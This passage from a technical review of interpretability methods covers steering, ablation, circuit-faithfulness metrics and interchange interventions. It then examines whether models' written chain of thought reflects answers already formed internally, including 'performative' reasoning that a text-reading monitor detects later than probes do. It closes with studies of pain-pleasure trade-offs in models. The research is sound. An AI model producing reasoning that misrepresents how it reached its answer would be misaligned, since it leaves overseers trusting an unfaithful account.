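They also questioned whether the patch in GPT-2 had worked at all. It switched the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. A large percentage change in the logit difference can leave the answer the same. For example, if the probability of the first of two answers falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference roughly halves, but the first answer is still the more likely one. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a partial effect still matters because several components often contribute to the same signal. Three with an effect of this size, they argued, would be enough to change the answer.

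The toy network shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself, but the −8% for the whole MLP layer does not depend on that step. It shows that the layer's normal response to the order of the names does not shift the answer the way patching along the DAS direction does. The layer might still contain two pathways that normally cancel out, with the DAS patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs. Wu and colleagues regard these effects as facts about the geometry of representations, not illusions. Under either interpretation, the DAS patch does not show that information in this layer determines the answer in a normal run.

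The risk is greatest when researchers find a direction by optimising its effect on the output, as in DAS. A probe trained on labels is less likely to include a dormant direction. In the two-entry example, a probe with a penalty on large weights would use only the first entry, because the second never varies.

### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can produce a false negative because the rest of the model can compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts that asked for facts. They used the logit lens to measure how much each layer directly raised the logit of the model's top answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because an ablation can also disrupt later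 layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

In the main example in "The Hydra Effect", ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct contribution of attention layer 20. The effect is named after the mythical creature that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less after the ablation. On average, these changes compensated only partially for the ablation.

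Something similar occurs in models that make predictions from tables of data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in these models. Performance sometimes dropped immediately after the altered layer but recovered by the end. In one model, TabPFN 2.5, performance typically did not recover from interventions on early layers.

Compensation suggests that some components switch on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that these components respond to the same signal all the time. They tested this on True/False questions, using pairs of statements that differ only in one detail that makes one true and the other false. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

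$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\, \frac{a - a'}{2}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it no longer distinguishes between the statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value. A component that switches on only after damage should contribute a constant amount until the signal becomes weak enough. One that always responds to the signal should change gradually, and Ahmad and colleagues propose a straight line:

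$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct answer's output margin, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the neuron, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the component's response to the neuron. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0.4 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the component contributes −0.6 in a normal run and 0.4 when the neuron's signal is removed. The component follows the same rule in both runs, even though the increase looks like it is compensating for the lost signal.

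In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total True/False margin. Of 81 directions in later layers that write words related to truth or falsity, 68 responded reliably to these main neurons, and 52 of those 68 responded in the opposing direction. Lines fitted at $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at $\pm\frac{1}{2}$ with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

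This is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task, although other smooth curves might fit as well. The response levelled off once $\lambda$ went beyond −1. The proportion of opposing components may also apply only to directions chosen for their connection with truth. The only other task was the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten attention heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule.

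The formula for $a(\lambda)$ also shows how much an ordinary ablation can overshoot. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, setting it to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -5$. This removes the neuron's information about truth, but also pushes its activation far below the false statement's value of 4. Setting the neuron to 5 removes only the difference between the two statements.

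An ablation correctly measures how the output changes when a component is missing, but it underestimates the component's direct contribution when later layers compensate. Suppose a component adds 3 to the output margin and a later one responds by subtracting 1. Ablating the first component lowers the margin by only 2, because the later one no longer subtracts 1. If the researcher holds the later component at its original value during the ablation, the margin falls by 3. Holding every later component fixed could hide real effects, because the representation may normally influence the output through some of them.

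### The same information in several places

An ablation can also mislead when a model has a spare copy of the information. Suppose a model answers "yes" when either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is above 0.5, and both are 1. Ablating either entry leaves the answer unchanged, so each appears unused, but ablating both changes the answer to "no".

Steering $x_1$ then works only towards "yes". If both entries are 0, raising $x_1$ by 1 produces "yes". If both are 1, lowering $x_1$ by any amount has no effect, because $x_2$ is still high enough. A researcher who only steers towards "yes" would miss that $x_2$ is a spare copy.

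*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, reports redundancy of this kind in a small model with eight attention heads per layer. Removing four, six or all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal. That accuracy is an average over the layers tested, so it could hide one layer that mattered more.

Information can also be spread across components so that patching any single one doesn't change the answer. In the GPT-2 task with two names, Wu and colleagues searched for a representation of name order in the attention heads. Patching along a direction in the attention module's whole output gave the predicted name in about 48% of cases. Patching along a direction within a single head succeeded in about 0% of cases, and patching the two most important heads together succeeded in less than 20%. Testing each head separately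 would have suggested that none carried the information.

Researchers therefore need to intervene on groups of components, as Jiang's repeated ablations do for directions within an activation. Ahmad and colleagues found that in models with two main neurons, changing both neurons affected later components more than changing either one alone. For small changes, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, because when they changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

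### Information that no single direction carries

A model might encode a concept in a combination of activation entries that no linear boundary can capture. Suppose the two entries have the same sign in class A, with activations $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and opposite signs in class B, with activations $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both classes average $(0, 0)$, so the difference in means is zero, and no linear probe can classify all four activations correctly. But a model whose output margin is $4x_1x_2$ classifies all four correctly.

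Steering along the first entry has no average effect in this model. Adding 0.5 to $x_1$ raises the margin for $(1, 1)$ from 4 to 6 and lowers it for $(-1, -1)$ from 4 to 2. But ablating $x_1$ makes the margin 0 for all four activations. A researcher looking only at averages would conclude that the model depends on the first entry but doesn't respond to steering along it. Plotting the effect of steering separately for positive and negative $x_2$ would show that steering raises the margin when $x_2$ is positive and lowers it when $x_2$ is negative.

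Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite evidence that some real networks encode information non-linearly, including recurrent networks that store sequences and language models that do addition. They also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear methods located the intermediate results, such as whether the first pair matched, in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Non-linear methods worked almost perfectly in every layer.

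This could mean that the third layer encodes the results non-linearly. But a flexible enough method can succeed even when the network does not compute the intermediate results.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter and colleagues examined a general way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher trains an invertible function, called an alignment map, that converts each activation into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher then swaps the coordinates for one variable between two inputs, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network finish. If the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap, this counts as evidence that the network implements it. Patching along a direction is a simple case in which the map is linear.

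They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
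- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain why the result holds. Since each input has its own activation, the map can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, so the map can send that combination to whichever activation makes the network give the required answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

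This can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters could be aligned with an algorithm for the task with two names. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses the answer. With non-linear maps, the alignment was almost perfect even for models with random, untrained weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map aligned it with the algorithm throughout training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the maps succeeded even when it did not.

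Restricting the map to linear functions makes the claim informative again. Linear maps did not align well with the untrained Pythia models, and as the models trained, the maps' success roughly followed the models' performance. However, this restriction assumes that the model encodes the relevant information linearly. Linear maps can miss information that the model uses, while unrestricted maps can find an algorithm that the model doesn't implement, and there is no agreed way to choose how complex a map should be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

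Another restriction is to require the map to work on unfamiliar inputs. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names but failed on names absent from training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can learn one that generalises. A third check is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. As with Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes, only the improvement over this baseline is evidence about the trained network.

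The theorem does not undermine steering along a fixed direction from a linear probe, because the researcher cannot adjust that direction separately for each input. But this problem would arise if a researcher replaced a failed linear probe with a much more flexible method, then treated success as proof of non-linear encoding.

### Choosing the next test

Steering and ablation can give four combinations of results, each with several possible explanations. In the table, "changes" means the intervention affects the answer more than matched controls do.

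| Steering | Ablation | Explanation still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The model uses the concept along this direction | Repeat both interventions on inputs from another source |
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The direction combines the concept with a correlated feature | Vary the concept and the feature independently, and intervene on each |
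| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one | Patch the whole activation, and patch along the direction without its disconnected part |
| Changes the answer | No change | The model has other copies of the information | Train new probes and ablate repeatedly, with random subspaces of equal size as a control |
| Changes the answer | No change | Later layers compensate for the ablation | Hold the suspected components at their original values during the ablation |
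| Changes the answer | No change | Steering activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs | Use smaller pushes, and check whether new units switch on |
| No change on average | Changes the answer | The model combines several directions non-linearly | Measure the effect of steering separately for different groups of inputs |
| No change on average | Changes the answer | The ablation produces an abnormal value or removes other information | Use the value from a matched input, and check other properties with validation probes |
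| No change | No change | The model reads the concept from another direction, layer or position | Patch whole activations at each layer and position |
| No change | No change | The information is spread across many components | Intervene on groups of components together |
| No change | No change | The intervention is too weak to detect an effect | Push by the same amount along the output margin's gradient |
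| No change | No change | The model does not use the concept in this task | Rule out the three previous explanations, then test another answer format |

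## How is an explanation of a decision tested for faithfulness?

Steering and ablation along one direction test a single step of a decision. A full explanation also has to cover where the information comes from, which components combine it and how the result reaches the output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. They use the term both for internal mechanisms they propose, such as a set of attention heads and the job each one does, and for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. These need separate tests because researchers could identify the mechanism correctly while the model's written reasoning is misleading.

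### How much of the output a circuit recovers

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. To test it, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the output margin remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look for such mechanisms, define faithfulness as

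$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the output margin of the full network, $m(C)$ is the margin when only the circuit is intact, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the margin when every component is ablated. If these are 4, 3 and 1, the circuit's faithfulness is $2/3$. Many studies leave out the baseline $m(\emptyset)$ and use $m(C)/m(N)$, which here is $3/4$. By that measure, a circuit with no components would score $1/4$.

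A high score is not enough, because the whole network always scores 1. A circuit should also be complete, including everything the model uses for the task, and minimal, including nothing else. The model in the earlier example answers "yes" when either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is above 0.5. On inputs where both are 1, a circuit containing only $x_1$ always gives the right answer, but it is incomplete. We can see this by removing $x_1$ from both the circuit and the full model, because the circuit then answers "no" while the model still answers "yes".

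Removing either entry alone leaves the answer unchanged, so to test minimality, researchers also check whether a component matters after they have removed some of the others.

### Why the score depends on the ablation

The discoverers of the best-known circuit in a language model, the one for the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, reported that it recovered 87% of the output margin. They had replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences that mention three different names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable choices. The score fell when the replacement outputs came from another sentence instead of an average, and also when heads were ablated at every token position instead of only the positions left out of the circuit. Ablating individual connections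 instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the average margins gives 67%, but averaging the two percentages (50% and 200%) gives 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have an average score near 100% while matching the model on few individual sentences.

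The choice of replacement value affects the score because it changes what the circuit has to account for. Zeroing a component removes all its information, whereas swapping in its value from another input removes only the information that differs between the two. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because researchers compiled it from a program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the model, but swapping its value changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zeroing.

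Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model. The methods searched by swapping values, but the list of correct connections assumed zeroing, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a list based on swapping, all three found the circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score is incomplete without the ablation method, because the suitable method depends on what is being explained. In the two-name task, zeroing suits an explanation of why the model outputs a name at all, and averaging suits an explanation of how it chooses between the names.

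### What the benchmark measures

MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, makes methods comparable by fixing these choices. It has four tasks: the two-name task, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Each question has fixed partner inputs for patching, and the main models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private, and the private questions for the two-name task use names that do not appear in the public data.

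The benchmark scores a circuit-finding method over many circuit sizes instead of one. If $C_k$ is the circuit the method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio is higher for circuits that perform the task well, while the circuit-model distance increases with any departure from the full model. Suppose one component adds 5 to the output margin and another subtracts 1, so the full margin is 4, and the margin without either is 0. A circuit with only the first component has a faithfulness of 5/4, or 1.25. This raises the performance ratio but counts as an error of 0.25 in the distance. The distance is the better measure of an explanation, because a component that lowers the margin still contributes to the model's decision.

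Both scores combine faithfulness with minimality by rewarding small circuits that are faithful. But half of the range of $k$ covers circuits that keep 50% to 100% of the connections, so the small circuits that make the most useful explanations get little weight in the scores.

Mueller and colleagues found that two approaches to identifying circuits worked best. One scores components by their estimated effect on the output, and the other uses optimisation to learn which components to keep. The benchmark also tests methods for finding a particular variable inside an activation, such as the position of the correct option. Of these methods, DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the activation's ordinary entries. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on examples of the intended effect, while an autoencoder learns its features without information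 about the task.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods for finding variables substantially improved scores in a later competition on the same benchmark. A higher score does not by itself mean that these methods describe the model better, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can fit an algorithm to an untrained network.

### Swapping the values of a variable

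The second part of the benchmark uses interchange interventions, which are patches that test a proposed algorithm. Suppose a model answers questions such as "What is 1 + 2 + 3?", and a researcher thinks it adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal $s$, then adds the third. The researcher also has a guess about where the model stores $s$. To test it, the researcher runs the model on 4 + 5 + 1, records the activation at that location, and patches it into the run on 1 + 2 + 3.

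If the place holds the subtotal, the model should now calculate $9 + 3 = 12$. Neither question has 12 as its correct answer, so the model is unlikely to produce it for another reason. If the place holds only the first number, the model should output $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$. If it holds the final answer, the model should output 10, and if the place has no influence, the model should still output 6.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. A good test uses mostly pairs for which competing explanations predict different answers. A patch from 2 + 1 + 5 should leave the answer at 6 because the subtotal is 3 in both questions, but a patch at a place the model ignores would also leave it at 6 and count as a success.

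The variable usually occupies only part of an activation. If the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this part, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_{\mathrm{base}} - Q^\top Q\,h_{\mathrm{base}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\mathrm{source}}$$

When $Q$ has a single row, this is patching along one direction. DAS chooses $Q$ to make the predicted answers as likely as possible, so researchers need to measure accuracy on pairs they did not use to find $Q$.

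### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar questions

If researchers have found the mechanism behind a model's correct answers, they should be able to predict when the model will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They took proposed mechanisms from earlier research, used DAS to locate their variables on questions the model answered correctly, and then changed the questions in ways that should not affect how to solve them.

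Their first method, counterfactual simulation, patches the variable from a new question into several questions that the model is known to answer correctly. In the two-name task, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. If the variable should be "first" for a new sentence and the model has computed it properly, patching it into the other sentences should make the model choose the first name in each. The score is the share of patches that work, or the average probability of the predicted answer.

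The second method, value probing, is closer to a margin test. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the part of the activation that holds it, again using questions the model answered correctly. For a new question, they use the classifier's probability for the most likely value as a score to predict whether the model's answer is correct. When the variable has two values, this probability is $\sigma(|w \cdot h + b|)$, which rises with the distance from the decision boundary. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so in this case the probability and the size of the probe margin give the same AUROC.

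They compared these methods with the model's output confidence and with a probe trained directly to predict whether answers were right from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for one change to each of the five tasks, with the best of four confidence measures. In the price and Harry Potter tasks, where the two versions of counterfactual simulation gave quite different results, the table uses the version that compares the final answers.

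| Task | Change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the name that is not repeated | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Decide whether a price is within a range | Another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Name a city's country | Both examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Answer exam questions (MMLU) | A distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
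| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested. The last-token probe scored from 0.804 to 0.955 on familiar questions but was much less reliable after the changes. Rewording the two-name task lowered the probe's score to 0.444, below chance.

In the city task, the model's confidence was a worse predictor of correctness when the questions were harder. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country, then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and its confidence in the first tokens of its answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.903. With examples from Suriname, its accuracy dropped to 72% and the AUROC to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.93 in both cases.

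Value probing was much less successful. Its average AUROC across all ten changes was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the last-token probe and 0.72 for confidence in the first tokens. Distance from the classifier's boundary for a variable the model uses therefore predicts mistakes only slightly better than ordinary confidence does. One reason is that the model can clearly encode the wrong value. If it has firmly encoded "second" when the right answer is the first name, the activation lies far from the boundary, and value probing predicts that the model will answer correctly. Huang and colleagues also suggest that unfamiliar activations should get low probabilities, but a linear classifier does not guarantee this.

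The comparisons in the MMLU and Harry Potter tasks do not separate causal from non-causal activations. In both tasks, the causal variable was located at the last token of the prompt, the same position as the ordinary probe, so probes trained on right and wrong answers got nearly identical scores whether or not researchers had chosen the position for its causal role. The other three tasks provide better evidence. In the two-name task with Chinese names, a probe trained this way scored 0.806 on the causal variable and 0.607 at the last token.

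Variables with higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally better predicted whether the model's answer was correct. However, some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it later gets the answer wrong.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

A model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, would be misleading if the model had settled on an answer beforehand and then written a justification.

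Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions about anachronisms, logical deductions, acceptable behaviour and the plausibility of statements about sports. The researchers used the difference in means at the last token before the reasoning began to predict the final answer. The AUROC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, 0.808 to 0.961 for sports, and 0.688 to 0.878 for logic.

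Gemma 2 9B got about 12% of the anachronism questions wrong, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUROC of roughly 0.88 for the model's own answers. These probes had an AUROC of 0.999, so the activation also contained information about which mistakes the model would make.

A model can reach an answer early, without needing its reasoning, and still change that answer when the reasoning is altered to support a different one. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the opposite conclusion, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, although the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

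One experiment tested whether the early direction affects the answer by adding it to the activation at every token after the prompt. Adding it changed more answers than adding random perpendicular directions of the same length, particularly in the larger models. The random directions also changed answers, and their effect generally levelled off when about half of the answers had changed. Guessing on yes/no questions would also change about half of the answers, so strong steering in any direction probably damages the model's reasoning.

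During steering, the models sometimes wrote text that was coherent but false. In one case, the model justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model worked out that a sports car was older than both a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that it was the newest. Cox and colleagues argue that steering cannot work only by changing the written reasoning, because in such cases the reasoning supports the original answer.

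This argument is weaker than it seems, because the steering was also applied to the tokens that state the answer. The direction could have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" as it answered. Stopping the steering before the answer would test this. Breakdowns were also common. In a random sample of 200 changed answers, another language model classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, 47 as having only false premises, and 40 as having only a conclusion that did not follow. When it repeated the task, it agreed with its own labels 81.5% of the time.

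The effect also largely disappeared in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Probes still predicted its answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the probe directions changed hardly any more answers than steering along random ones. The researchers suggest that such models depend more on the text they write. It is also possible that their method does not work on this model, since they had no direction known to change its answers.

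### Changes of belief during reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from its partial reasoning. They tested two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from the start of their reasoning to the end. The first method was a probe that combined the activations from all the tokens so far, because probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The second was forced answering, in which the researchers interrupted the model and asked for its answer. The third was a monitor, a separate language model that read only the text and reported an answer if the text had already indicated one.

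On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together, at least in DeepSeek-R1. For that model, the difference in how probe and monitor accuracy rose during the reasoning was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

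Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer. The gap between the probe and the monitor alone does not establish this, because the monitor cannot detect an answer until the text indicates one, and a model might lean towards an answer while still checking it. Stopping the model early better shows how much the extra text contributes. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. This suggests that most, but not all, of the remaining reasoning was unnecessary for the answer.

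Other reasoning did accompany a change in the model's internal state. In a question about a line of Python 3 code, the probe was 90% confident in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers looked for steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. Such steps were therefore about twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident, which does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large changes in belief.

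The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's prediction as at other times. This did not happen on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written change tended to come before the change in the probe's prediction. The results depended on the number of steps and the size of change that the researchers chose. So the probes can identify responses in which the model was uncertain, but they do not reliably show whether a particular "wait" reflects a change of mind at that moment.

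### Arithmetic that the model works out as it writes

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found little sign of early answers in a controlled study of arithmetic, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with worked examples in the prompt that taught the models to write out each step, ending with "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6". They trained separate probes for each variable at every layer and token position, and tested them on problems that shared no sums with the training problems.

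Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probe identified B correctly in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. During the reasoning, both figures reached 100%, usually a few tokens before the model wrote the number. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem included a variable C that was not needed for the answer, no probe identified it more than 44% of the time, so the model apparently did not finish unnecessary calculations.

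Kudo and colleagues then patched activations from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the text of the written steps fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching activations in those steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, especially at the last equation that contained the necessary information. Patching activations in the original problem had little effect. In some other model families, the original problem weakly influenced intermediate results such as B.

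Patching the original problem had a small effect partly because the written steps repeat the equations, so the model could still read the original numbers there. The experiment shows that the final answer depended on the reasoning, and that no early answer stored in the patched blocks overrode it. It does not show what happens when a model can write different steps.

This result conflicts less with the other studies than it first appears to, because the arithmetic problems require several steps, while a model can often recognise an anachronism or recall a fact immediately. Kudo and colleagues point out that early answers in the yes/no study were also hardest to detect in the logic task, where written reasoning helped most. But within the logic task, that pattern does not hold across models. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, the largest gain of any model, yet its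 early answers were the easiest to predict, while those of Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing from reasoning, were the hardest. A low probe score before the reasoning begins may therefore mean that the model has yet to compute its answer, or just that its answer is close to a guess.

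## What do these tests show about pain, emotion and preference in models?

Researchers also use probes and interventions in the debate about whether AI systems could have welfare. Many ethical theories give special weight to experience that feels good or bad, called valenced experience. Nobody can observe experience in a model directly, but researchers can test whether a representation of pain, emotion or preference influences the model's choices.

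In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested models' behaviour. They adapted a method from animal research, where an animal's willingness to put up with something unpleasant for a reward counts as some evidence that it feels pain and pleasure. They asked each model to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and told it that it would receive the number of points it chose. In one version, they told the model that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", either rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another, choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times on nine models.

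Without pain or pleasure in the prompt, every model always chose 3. When the prompt rated pain with a number, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ accepted weak pain for the extra point but avoided pain above some threshold. For Claude, each extra point of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, perhaps because of safety measures. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", so it may not have ranked the words as people do.

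Keeling and colleagues suggest that research on internal mechanisms could help decide between two interpretations of the trade-offs. The models may represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to imitate human choices without being motivated themselves, or the representations may motivate the models.

### Pain and pleasure in Gemma

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked inside one model, Gemma-2-9B-it. They first checked how it plays the game.

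| What the prompt adds | Trials | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 500 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 400 | 393 | 2 |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 500 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 400 | 1 | 397 |

Gemma avoided pain rated 1 as reliably as pain rated 10, so it did not trade pain against points the way Claude did. Numerical pain and numerical pleasure also led to the same answer, so the difference between them cannot by itself explain whether the model chooses 2 or 3.

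The output margin in this study is the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3". Because the vocabulary has several tokens for each digit, such as "2" with and without a space before it, Bianco and Shiller pooled them:

$$z_2 = \log \sum_i e^{z_{2,i}}$$

If two versions of "2" have logits of 3 and 1, the pooled logit is 3.13, which gives the same probability as the two tokens together.

The average margin before any intervention was 1.25, which gives "2" about 78% of the two digits' combined probability. This seems inconsistent with the first check, where the model never chose "3" in the 500 trials with numerical pain. At that margin, it should have done so in roughly 110 of them. The experiments on activations may have used a different prompt format or only a few of the prompts.

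### Why the probe was perfect

Bianco and Shiller trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probes separated pain from pleasure with an AUROC of 1.00, starting with the attention output in the first block (layer 0). All the prompts end in the same words, so the last token's activation is the same in every prompt until attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The first attention module can copy a little information about whether the word was "pain" or "pleasure", which is enough for perfect separation.

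The researchers also tested the probes on the same prompts they were trained on. The templates produce only 36 different prompts, and each activation has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe could probably have separated the prompts under any labelling, even a random one. For future work, the researchers propose training on the numerical prompts and testing on the verbal ones, which would be a better test.

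Their word-count baseline had an AUROC of 0.259, which they convert to 0.741 by reversing its predictions. They conclude that the wording explains only part of the probe's success. However, every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and no pleasure prompt does, so counting that one word separates the two groups perfectly, and the baseline should have scored 1.00. A score below chance suggests that something went wrong in fitting or scoring the baseline.

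Descriptions that never mention pain or pleasure would make the test harder but would still leave some clues in the wording. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. The test sentences, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", came from *The Pain Axis*, a 2026 study by Tagliabue and colleagues. The controls included descriptions of fear, sadness and neutral events. Counting keywords gave an AUROC of at most 0.73. Averaging the static vectors of a sentence's words gave 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the activations of 25 language models. The activations had a clearer advantage on intense positive experiences, which all 25 models separated from pain, while the static vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71.

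Bianco and Shiller could also predict the intensity of the pain or pleasure. For the numerical prompts, the best probes used attention outputs at the last token and explained 80% of the variation in pain and 83% in pleasure. These probes share the problem of being fitted and scored on the same prompts. Since the intensity of pain hardly affected Gemma's choices, the model could represent it without using it in this game.

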